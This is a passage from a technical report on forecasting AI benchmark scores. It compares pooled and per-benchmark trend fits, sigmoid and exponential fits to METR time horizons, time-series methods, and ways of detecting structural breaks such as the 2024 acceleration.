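The last two figures are too favourable because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 known scores and ten are revealed, ten of the 25 errors are zero, so the median, which is the 13th smallest, is only the third smallest of the 15 real errors. With one score revealed, the distortion is negligible. Revealing more scores almost certainly helps, but less than the table indicates.

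Even if the error estimates were accurate, this would not forecast an unreleased model's scores, because someone has to run the model on at least one benchmark first. It tests whether the relations between benchmarks hold for later models. A median error of 9 points when predicting from a single known score suggests that they roughly do.

Another experiment shows that scores from older models become less useful for predicting those of new ones. The researchers sorted all 84 models by release date and revealed three scores for each model in the newest third, then predicted the rest. Predictions were significantly better when BenchPress had learned from the middle third than from the oldest third (*p* = 0.002). Removing the models most similar to the one being predicted also made predictions significantly worse.

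Very high correlations between benchmarks can be misleading. The typical benchmark in the table has a correlation of 0.97 with the one most closely related to it, but some of these figures come from very few models. GDPval, which covers professional work, and WideSearch, a web-search test, have a correlation of 0.99 across only five models, all near the frontier. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that with so few models, almost any two benchmarks will appear related. A pooled forecast for a new benchmark may have to rely on correlations like these.

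### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Forecasting next year's record score means predicting the score of a model that is probably stronger than every model in the data. Most tests of missing-score methods don't measure how well the methods do this, because the hidden scores mostly belong to models that are no stronger than some other model in the table.

Ruan and colleagues did test it. Their observational scaling laws link compute to capability and capability to performance on a new task:

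$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log(\text{compute}_m) + \nu_f, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + a$$

Here $S_m$ is a short list of capabilities taken from the principal components, and $E_m$ is the error rate on the new task. Each family of models, such as Llama 2, has its own $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$, while β and *a* are the same for all families. Families therefore differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but a given capability leads to the same performance in every family. Within families, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

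They report that the second equation, fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, precisely predicted GPT-4's performance on tests of AI agents. This is encouraging for pooling, because the relation held well beyond the range of the data. But the test covered only one model, and the prediction started from GPT-4's known scores on simpler benchmarks. It shows that a stronger model's capability can be converted into a score, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted GPT-4's capability before its release.

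Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied the same approach to their own table. The better of two versions had a median error of 5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. The method needs a fixed set of benchmarks on which nearly every model has a score, which a sparse table lacks. They still consider it better for predicting a stronger model's scores from those of weaker models alone, which BenchPress wasn't designed to do.

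Studies that predict a new model's full benchmark score from its answers to a few questions are less encouraging. The prediction methods are fitted to models that have answered every question. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that the predictions are reliable only if the new model performs similarly to those models. Accuracy falls when the method is fitted to weaker models and tested on stronger ones.

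Suppose, for example, that a benchmark has 40 easy and 60 hard questions, and the weaker models answer some of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. The researcher picks a subset of four easy and six hard questions. Among the weaker models, each correct easy answer in the subset goes with about 10 more points on the full benchmark. Because these models miss every hard question, their results can't be used to estimate how much a correct hard answer adds to the full score, and a regression will typically give the hard questions no weight. Now a stronger model answers all four easy questions and three of the six hard ones. The regression predicts 40%, but if the subset is representative, the true score is about 70%, the same as the share of subset questions the model answered correctly.

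Pooling across benchmarks carries a similar risk. Scores from weaker models make the estimates of $\alpha_b$ and $D_b$ more precise, but they reflect how scores relate to capability among weaker models. If that relation changes at higher capabilities, for example because developers begin to train for the benchmark's tasks, more data from old models will make the forecaster more confident in the wrong curve. Fitting the curve to recent models reduces this error but makes the estimates noisier. A separate trend can fail in the same way, but it is fitted to record-setting models, which are closer to the ones it predicts.

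## Fitting a trend to one short series

A forecaster who extrapolates each benchmark separately must first choose which kind of curve to fit. The formulas in the second section assumed a straight line and showed how precisely a few scores determine its slope. With a short series, the choice of curve can affect the forecast more than imprecision in the slope does, because several curves often fit the past scores about equally well and then diverge.

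### METR's exponential trend

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, publishes the best-known series of this kind. The series tracks each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Unlike a benchmark score, which can't exceed 100%, a time horizon has no maximum, so a forecaster can't assume that its growth will level off at a known point.

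Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. For each model *m*, they fitted

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta_m(\ln h_m - \ln t)\big)$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, $h_m$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta_m$ sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how the fit chooses $h_m$ and $\beta_m$ to maximise the weighted likelihood of the model's successes and failures. The equation resembles the capability equation in the last section, but human working time takes the place of an estimated difficulty. Each horizon therefore combines results from many tasks, while the trend over time is still a fit to one series.

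Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the time horizon on release date for 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days). R² was at least 0.96. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly.

Kwa and colleagues also considered curves with more parameters but rejected them, because two parameters already fit the 12 models well and they expected more to cause overfitting. A double exponential, in which the growth rate also increases, includes ordinary exponential growth as a special case, so it can always fit at least as well. A logistic curve starts out looking like an exponential, so without signs of a slowdown the data can't be used to estimate when a plateau will come. Random-growth models that can reach infinity tend to have very wide forecast ranges. The risk of overfitting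 is a good reason to distrust forecasts from curves with more parameters, but it isn't evidence that exponential growth will continue.

A logistic curve's plateau is hard to detect early. When the curve has reached a fraction *f* of its ceiling, its height is 1 − *f* times that of the exponential it resembled at the start. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is only 10% lower than the exponential. At the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, it is half as high. With an initial doubling time of 207 days, the curve takes 1.8 years to get from a tenth of its ceiling to the inflection point. Even a factor of two is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between models. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9 minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released less than six weeks later, had a horizon of 18 minutes.

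Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to estimate when the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval accounts for the limited samples of tasks, runs and models, but not for a possible change in the trend. They say most of their uncertainty comes from such changes and from doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work.

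An error in the slope also matters far more than an error in the level. The paper starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts a one-month horizon 4.8 years away. Reaching it would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years longer if the doubling time were twice as long.

### A sigmoid fitted to the same series

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They concluded that a plateau was about as plausible as continued exponential growth.

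On their measure, the sigmoid fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But they fitted the sigmoid by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised squared errors in its logarithm. When errors are measured in the horizon itself, the newest models account for most of the total. A 10% miss on o3's 110 minutes is 11 minutes, while a tenfold overestimate of GPT-2's 2 seconds is only 18 seconds. The comparison therefore favours the curve that follows the last few models most closely.

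Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts, in which reasoning training multiplies the capability of the underlying language model:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big[1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big]$$

Here *d* is the release date, *b* is base capability, and *r* is reasoning capability, which is zero for models without reasoning. With a sigmoid for each part, the estimated inflection points were November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. The mean squared error was 204 with sigmoids and 2,875 with exponentials.

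That last figure shows that these errors are poor evidence of the trend's shape. If $\gamma_2$ is close to zero, the two-part exponential is almost the same as METR's exponential, so it could have had an error of about 340. It did far worse because the researchers chose its parameters to fit the results on individual tasks, not to minimise this error. They acknowledge that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair, that their models have more parameters, and that they did not test the models on later data.

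The two-part model also explains how an exponential trend could last a long time and then stop. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several sigmoids with staggered inflection points grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last inflection. On this view, long-run growth depends on new technologies arriving before gains from the old ones end. A curve fitted to past horizons cannot predict whether another will arrive.

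Later data contradicted the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so a curve with its inflection point near o3's 110 minutes in mid-2025 would level off at around four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, although with a revised set of tasks. METR's original exponential was also too low. Extended from o3 with a doubling time of 207 days, it gives about five hours for February 2026 and reaches 12 hours about nine months later.

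These results are a weaker test of the two-part model, because its forecasts stayed close to those of METR's exponential until about July 2026. Later forecasts are hard to check because METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it already put Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. The paper's version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), still places the inflection point in the past.

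The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists this forecast first among plateaus that forecasters predicted too early. The others are United Nations projections that falling birth rates would stabilise and repeated forecasts that growth in solar power would level off. The list includes only failures, so it can't show how often such predictions are wrong. The post also gives an example of growth that did stop. The airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since the last new engine technology reached its limit.

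For trends that nobody understands, the post recommends assuming that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In its mathematical form, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a probability of

$$\frac{T}{T+x}$$

of lasting at least *x* more. Counting from 2019, the post takes *T* as seven years, which gives a 22% chance of a change within two years. The answer depends heavily on the starting date, though. METR's trend appears to have become steeper around 2024, and with *T* equal to two years the chance rises to 50%. The rule also doesn't say whether growth will speed up or slow down, and it is of little use for a benchmark whose scores are already approaching 100%.

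### Equal fits with different futures

A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, with models up to December 2025, compared four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law, and a curve that levels off. Ability corresponds roughly to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. The quadratic and the power law both gave faster than exponential growth in the horizon.

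All four curves predicted success on METR's tasks about equally well. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.067 for each. Their scores were also close on a stricter measure, which estimates how well a curve predicts results left out of the fit. Adding data back to 2019 didn't change this. But in the forecasts, the curve that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three eventually did.

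The scores are nearly equal partly because the reanalysis gives each AI model its own ability, which can depart from the trend. If a curve is too low at some date, the abilities of the models released then can be estimated above it, so the predicted task results hardly change. The test also leaves out individual results from models already in the data, so it is more like predicting missing scores than forecasting. A fair test of the curves would leave out all the models released after some date. Like the studies by Kwa and Ge, the reanalysis compares curves for one series and doesn't compare separate trends with pooled regression across benchmarks.

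### Growth curves for benchmark records

The same problem affects ordinary benchmark scores. Krakauer fitted three curves to the frontier series of each of five benchmarks. The logistic and Gompertz curves are both S-shaped, but a Gompertz curve grows fastest at 37% of its ceiling instead of 50% and approaches the ceiling more gradually. Both have four parameters, while a straight line has two.

He chose between them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

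$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat L$$

Here *k* is the number of estimated parameters and $\hat L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. Lower values are better, and each extra parameter adds a penalty of 2 points.

| Benchmark | Records | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line | Ceiling of selected curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | **25.9** | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | **43.5** | none |
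| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | **36.0** | none |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | **34.7** | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8 | **16.7** | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

On MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, all three curves are within 2.3 points of each other, which is too close to favour any of them strongly. On GPQA Diamond, a straight line is clearly worse, but the two S-shaped curves differ by only 0.1. Three of the selected curves also can't be right as long-run forecasts, because the straight lines for GSM8K and MATH will pass 100% and the HumanEval curve has a ceiling of 104%.

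AIC is also unreliable with so few records. Statisticians often add a correction for small samples, which for *n* observations is

$$\frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

Counting the error variance as a parameter, we get *k* = 5 for the S-shaped curves and *k* = 3 for the line. On GPQA Diamond, the correction adds 30 points to the logistic curve and 6 to the line, which reverses their ranking. The straight line ranks best under the corrected criterion on all five benchmarks. The correction is only approximate for S-shaped curves, but it shows that these series are too short to justify a four-parameter curve on statistical grounds alone. The reason to use an S-shape is that scores can't exceed 100%.

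AIC estimates how well a fitted curve would predict a fresh set of scores from the same period. More data would make that estimate more reliable, but it still wouldn't measure forecasting accuracy, because two curves that predict those scores equally well can differ by 20 points two years later. AIC also assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for record scores, which can never fall. Krakauer uses the curves to describe past growth and doesn't test them on later scores.

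### A ceiling below 100%

An S-shaped forecast also depends on the highest achievable score. On Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 5% at launch in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026. If the maximum is 100%, that is a rise from −2.94 to −0.08 in logits, or 0.286 a month. Four more months at this rate give 1.07 logits, a forecast of 74% for September 2026.

However, according to Epoch AI, 40% of the original Tier 4 problems had errors. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest achievable score was 60%, and the record in May was 80% of that maximum. Dividing both scores by 0.6 before taking logits gives a rise from −2.40 to 1.39. The same straight-line method then predicts 2.90 logits for September, or 95% of the highest achievable score.

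The forecast is sensitive to the assumed ceiling:

| Ceiling | Record in May 2026, as a share of the ceiling | Forecast for September, as a share of the ceiling | Forecast on the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48% | 74% | 74% |
| 80% | 60% | 84% | 67% |
| 60% | 80% | 95% | 57% |
| 50% | 96% | 99.5% | 50% |

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems. The forecast with a 60% ceiling is much closer to this than the forecast of 74%, but it was calculated after the event. A line through two points leaves no data to check the fit, and the corrected set isn't the same test as the original. A forecaster in May also wouldn't have had the corrected set, which came out in June. The close match could be partly luck too, because a single strong release determined the result.

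Noise in the first score hardly matters by comparison. The original tier had 50 problems, so a score near 5% means two or three correct answers. Starting from 4% or 6% instead of 5% changes the 74% forecast by less than 3 points.

A wrong ceiling can also make steady progress look like an acceleration. With a ceiling of 100%, the September result implies that the logit score rose 3.3 times as fast after May as before. With a ceiling of 60% on the old problems, it rose 1.5 times as fast. Most of the apparent acceleration could therefore have come from replacing faulty problems. Pooled methods also need the right ceiling, but they can use other benchmarks to estimate separately how fast models were improving.

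### ARIMA and exponential smoothing

A forecaster can use a standard time-series method that predicts each value from earlier ones instead of choosing a growth curve. For a series with a trend, an ARIMA model usually works with the changes between successive values, predicting each change from earlier changes and forecast errors. The simplest version with a trend adds the average change at every step.

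Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the current level, in which older values count for less and less. Its simple form predicts that this level will continue. Holt's method adds a running estimate of the trend, and a damped version makes the trend fade:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\, b_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the level, $b_t$ is the latest trend per step, *h* is the number of steps ahead, and φ is a damping factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the current record is 50%, or 0 logits, and the trend is 0.5 logits per step. Four steps ahead, Holt's method without damping predicts 2 logits, or 88%. With φ at 0.8, it predicts 1.18 logits, or 77%, and the damped forecast approaches 88% only as *h* becomes very large.

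Damping limits the error from extrapolating a temporary burst of progress. But a series that has risen steadily contains little information about how fast its trend will fade, so estimating the damping parameter φ from it is as hard as estimating when scores will plateau.

Irregular release dates cause a separate problem, because the usual forms of these methods measure time in steps rather than days. Benchmark Y in the first section has records of 25%, 50% and 75% at years 0, 1.5 and 2. The two increases are equal in logits, but the first took three times as long. If we treat the records as evenly spaced, we can predict the next record but not its date.

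A common solution is to put the series on a regular grid and repeat the old record until a new one arrives. This makes stalls visible in the data, but the repeated values add no new scores, and the grid spacing can affect the forecast. Suppose Holt's method gives full weight to the latest change. On a half-yearly grid, Y rose by 1.10 logits in the last step, so the forecast for year 3 is 96%. On a quarterly grid, the same rise appears within a single quarter, and the forecast is 99.6%. Using the average change over the whole period gives 90% on both grids.

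Very short series also provide little data for estimation. Eight records give only seven changes. An ARIMA model with terms for the average change, the previous change and the previous error has three coefficients and an error variance to estimate from them. A damped trend needs two smoothing weights, a damping factor, and a starting level and trend. Automatic selection will often choose the simplest versions, persistence or a constant average change, so readers can tell little about the forecast from the method's name.

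### How these methods did on fixed models

Thomas and colleagues ran the most direct test of these methods on AI scores. They forecast how 19 fixed models would score on the next year's or next month's questions, so changes in score reflect changes in the questions, not progress by new models.

The test was also run on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems released from May 2023 to April 2025. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. "Damped trend" is the damped form of Holt's method.

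| Method | 12 datasets, next year | Next month | LiveCodeBench, next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Damped trend | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

The monthly test left out two of the 12 datasets, which lacked suitable dates.

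In the yearly test, only Chronos-2 beat persistence, by 3%. The linear trend's error was 38% higher than persistence's. Persistence did relatively worse in the monthly test, probably because monthly scores are noisier and averaging several of them removes some of the noise. On LiveCodeBench, persistence had the lowest error and the linear trend's was almost as low. ARIMA had the second-highest error there, after the historical mean.

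More elaborate methods therefore don't reliably beat a simple one on series of this length. This ranking may not hold for frontier series, however. A fixed model's score doesn't rise steadily with new releases, so persistence and simple smoothing suit it. Both will forecast too low on a benchmark where the record rises quickly. A linear trend could be the better choice there, even though it adds error in Thomas and colleagues' yearly data.

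### Pretrained forecasters on short series

A pretrained forecaster such as Chronos-2 is a global method, as defined in the second section, because its parameters are fitted to many series at once. It can forecast from a few values without being fitted to them, which makes it attractive when a benchmark has too few records for ARIMA.

In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) compared six earlier pretrained forecasters with four standard methods trained on each series: a naive forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and a tree-based model. They used 30 datasets from fields such as energy, health and retail, none of which contained AI benchmark scores. They required at least 15 observations to fit the standard methods, so no frontier series in Krakauer's data would have been long enough.

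The table gives scaled errors for the five datasets with the shortest training series.

| Dataset | Training observations | Best pretrained forecaster | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3, quarterly | 26 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| M4, monthly | 46 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| M3, monthly | 49 | 2.06 | 0.60 |
| Hospital, monthly | 50 | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| Dominick (retail), weekly | 54 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The best pretrained forecaster had half the error of the best standard method on one dataset and more than three times its error on another. Jerome and Simon identified the best methods in both columns after seeing the errors. A forecaster would have to choose beforehand, and no single method was best on every dataset. The pretrained forecasters may also have been trained on some of the datasets, which are public.

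Further training on the series itself usually made forecasts worse when the series was short. Jerome and Simon trained only a small number of added parameters, and the best forecaster's error rose by 28% on the M3 quarterly data and by 51% on the M4 monthly data.

For series with fewer than 700 training observations and a noticeable seasonal pattern, Jerome and Simon recommend starting with a pretrained forecaster and comparing it with standard methods as data accumulate. This rule does not cover benchmark records, which have no obvious seasonal pattern. For such cases, they recommend a trial on 5–10% of the data, which is less than one record for a frontier series of eight.

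## What happens when the trend changes

A curve fitted to past scores predicts future scores well only while the pace of progress stays the same. How well pooling works after a structural break depends heavily on whether the break affects all benchmarks or only some.

The slope of benchmark *b* is $s_b = \alpha_b \times g$, where $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's sensitivity to general capability and $g$ is the yearly growth of that capability. A shared break is a change in $g$, which changes all the slopes by the same factor. This can happen, for example, when developers find a training method that helps on every kind of task. A local break is a change in $\alpha_b$ on some benchmarks, for instance because developers have started to train for those tasks.

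### Shared breaks

Suppose the rate of progress on ten benchmarks doubles at the same moment, from 1.19 to 2.38 logits per year. Each benchmark gets a new score every quarter, with random errors of 0.3 logits, and the forecaster knows the old trend exactly. After three months, the expected score on each benchmark is 0.30 logits above the old line, about the size of a typical error. Averaging over benchmarks makes the change easier to detect. The table gives the expected estimate of the change in slope, divided by its standard error. Values above 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

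| Months since the break | One benchmark | Ten, with independent errors | Ten, with errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 11.7 | 5.0 |

Pooling therefore detects a shared break sooner, although realistic correlations between benchmarks remove most of the advantage.

Until the forecaster notices the break, pooled forecasts are wrong in the same direction on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability grew by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. Extending the old rate for a year from that date would have produced a forecast 0.34 units too low. On a benchmark with a score of 50% at the start and an $\alpha_b$ of 4, the forecast would have been 80% and the actual score 94%. With an $\alpha_b$ of 2, the figures would have been 67% and 80%. These errors don't cancel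 out across benchmarks, so a backtest on dozens of benchmarks could show dozens of large misses with the same cause.

Separate trends also miss a break that comes after their data end, but they can recover sooner on new benchmarks. A benchmark published after the break has only new scores, so a trend fitted to it alone reflects the new rate, though noisily. A shared slope gives the most weight to benchmarks with long histories, which mostly reflect the old rate. For example, a new benchmark that starts at 10% and rises by 2.38 logits per year will reach 55% in a year, but the forecast is 27% if the shared slope is still 1.19.

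### Local breaks

If progress doubles on only one of the ten benchmarks, and all ten have equal weight, the shared slope will rise from 1.19 to 1.31. After a year, the forecast for the changed benchmark will be 1.07 logits too low, and the forecasts for the other nine will be 0.12 logits too high. Partial pooling reduces this error but doesn't remove it, because it treats part of the unusual slope as noise. A forecaster can look for such a change by checking whether one benchmark's recent scores are all above the pooled line.

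In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found a break in the trend for one measure of AI performance but not for another. They tested how well 20 models plan machine-learning experiments on eight tasks, with the same AI agent writing the code for every model. Their compute multiplier is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. Their performance multiplier compares final scores regardless of computing time.

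Among frontier models, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (*p* < 0.001). The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break (*p* = 0.12). Both measures come from the same runs, so a difference in models or tasks can't explain the contrast. But the test doesn't rule out a smaller break in the performance multiplier, and the compute multiplier's 14.0-month doubling time is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6.6 to 54 months.

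Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the compute multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of the date. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 index points before the break and every 4.6 points after it. Faster growth in general capability would not have changed this relation, so the break looks like a change in $\alpha_b$ and not only in *g*. A two-step forecast would have missed the break even with a perfect prediction of capability, because its second step uses the relation from older models.

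### How much old data to keep

The obvious response to a break is to discard all the data from before it. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this is often a mistake. They split the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

$$\sigma^2\,(1 + B + E)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the new observation's error, *B* is the squared bias that old data introduce, and *E* is the error from estimating the trend with limited data. Starting the estimation window further back before the break never reduces *B*, and it never increases *E* if the old data are no noisier than the new. The best window therefore contains more old data when the break is small, when few observations have arrived since, or when the noise increased at the break.

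These results hold when the explanatory variables are unrelated to the errors at every date. The calendar date meets this condition, but past scores don't. For models that predict each value from earlier ones, the best window also depends on the direction of the break, according to *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*.

Suppose a benchmark gets a score every quarter, starting a year before the break, and the scores have errors of 0.3 logits. At the break, the trend bends but doesn't jump. The forecaster knows the date of the break and wants to predict the score six months after the latest one. The table gives the largest change in slope, in logits per year, for which fitting the line to all the scores is still better. The last column is for ten benchmarks that share a slope, break in the same way and have errors correlated at 0.5.

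| Time since the break | One benchmark | Shared slope from ten |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 9 months | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 12 months | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 18 months | 0.52 | 0.40 |

If the rate of progress doubles from 1.19 logits per year, it is better to drop the scores from before the change after six months, though only barely for a single benchmark. If the rate rises by half, or 0.6 logits per year, a forecaster with one benchmark should keep the old scores for more than a year. With a shared slope, the forecaster should drop them sooner, because ten benchmarks give a fairly precise slope even over a short period. Pooling therefore works well with short windows when the trend changes on all ten benchmarks, but if it changes on only one, the other nine contain no information about the new slope.

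Pesaran and Timmermann suggest a window with at least two or three times as many observations as parameters. A straight line has two parameters, so that means at least four to six scores, which may take more than a year to accumulate in a frontier series.

### The faster trend since 2024

The best-documented change in trend is the speed-up of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from 6 points a year for non-reasoning models to the 14 points a year Epoch AI has measured since September 2024.

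A more detailed test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, which compares eight curves on four measures. The measures are the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. The curves are:

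- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line that may bend once, at a date the fit chooses
- five curves that bend smoothly upwards, from a gentle logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date

Epoch AI used an expanding window that started with at least four or five data points and grew by one observation with each fit. Its main measure was the RMSE over the six months after each cutoff, a horizon it chose in advance. It repeated the test with four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record-setting models or interpolating between records day by day, and reached the same broad conclusions.

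Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best.

Epoch AI checked how secure these rankings were by leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for daily series. A curve joined the set of best-performing fits if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these cases. With 20 observations or fewer, a single influential model is enough to put a curve in that set. Epoch AI describes the procedure as an approximate check, not a formal test.

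On each of the three accelerating measures, several upward-bending curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. Six months is too short to tell the curves apart. If a line rises by 14 index points a year, and a curve starts at the same rate but its annual rate increases by 2 points each year, they differ by a quarter of a point after six months and by 4 points after two years. By comparison, the 90% interval for a single leading model, such as GPT-5.5 Pro, is about 6 points wide.

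The three measures are also not fully independent, so together they provide weaker confirmation than three separate measures would. The mathematics index and Ho and colleagues' capability scale both include FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME mathematics exam. Capability on that scale also predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85. Epoch AI adds that all three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers.

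WeirdML V2 could therefore have had no break. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working with few attempts and no tools. Without a break, a slope shared with the other measures would predict too much progress on WeirdML V2. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test may have been too weak to detect a break.

The winning split also benefits from hindsight. The first cutoff for the Capabilities Index was June 2024, when no company had released a reasoning model. A forecaster then couldn't have fitted a second line and had no reason to divide models this way. Even at the end of 2024, there were very few reasoning models from which to estimate a new slope. The low error is good evidence that the split describes what happened, but much weaker evidence that anybody could have forecast it. The study also doesn't compare pooled with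 separate forecasts, because it predicts four general measures and no individual benchmark scores.

### Dating the break

The date of the change is hard to establish. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined lines to their capability estimates and found a bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. When they included the sparse data from before 2023, the bend came in mid-2024 and the estimated speed-up fell from 1.95-fold to about 1.7-fold.

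METR's time horizons also bend at about this time, but the estimated date depends on which models are in the data. One reanalysis fitted two joined lines to the record-setting models thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of them. The median date for the bend was late April 2024, and half of the estimates fell between February and May 2024. The 5th percentile was the start of 2023, almost 16 months before the median, while the 95th percentile was less than three weeks after the median. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because any two samples share most of their models.

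Reasoning models could still be the cause even if the fitted bend falls in the spring of 2024. Separate straight lines through the record-setting models in Epoch AI's list before and after September 2024 are nearly 5 points apart at that date, so there was a jump as well as a change in slope. If we extend the later line backwards, it meets the earlier one in February 2024. A fit that forces its two segments to join can't represent a jump, so it tends to place the bend too early.

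The same list contains evidence against this explanation. The non-reasoning record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and then by 11 points over the next year. The rate of 6 points a year is an average of a very slow year and a fast one, and progress may have sped up before reasoning models arrived. Measurement error could explain part of the difference between the two years, since the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130.

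The cause of the faster rate affects how long it is likely to last. Ge and colleagues expected the gains from reasoning training to start levelling off soon. The Capabilities Index showed no sign of this up to mid-2026. Its frontier rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Detecting a break as it happens

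All these estimates were made after the break had happened. To find out how soon a forecaster could detect a break, Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress that suddenly speeds up. A typical run had 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, with each model scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They estimated capabilities from the scores and fitted two joined lines to the frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a threshold.

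When every model's rate of progress doubled and noise was moderate, the change took two to three months to detect. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Increasing it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The method raised many false alarms, though. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that progress will really double, and that the method always detects a doubling. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then

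$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.38} = 40\%$$

Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. A forecaster who instead discards the old data will extend a noisy new slope, and with pooling the error will affect every benchmark. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. Even a threshold of two would have missed the 1.95-fold acceleration in the real data.

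The simulations also cover only breaks that affect all benchmarks alike, because every simulated score depends on a single capability number. They don't show how well the method would detect a break confined to some benchmarks.

Missing the 2024 change in trend would not have made forecasts badly wrong. When Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend from the start of September 2024, their forecast for the following year was only slightly too low, even though every later record came from a reasoning model. If progress had already sped up in April, the data up to September included several months of the faster trend, which would help explain the small error.

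### Methods with different memories

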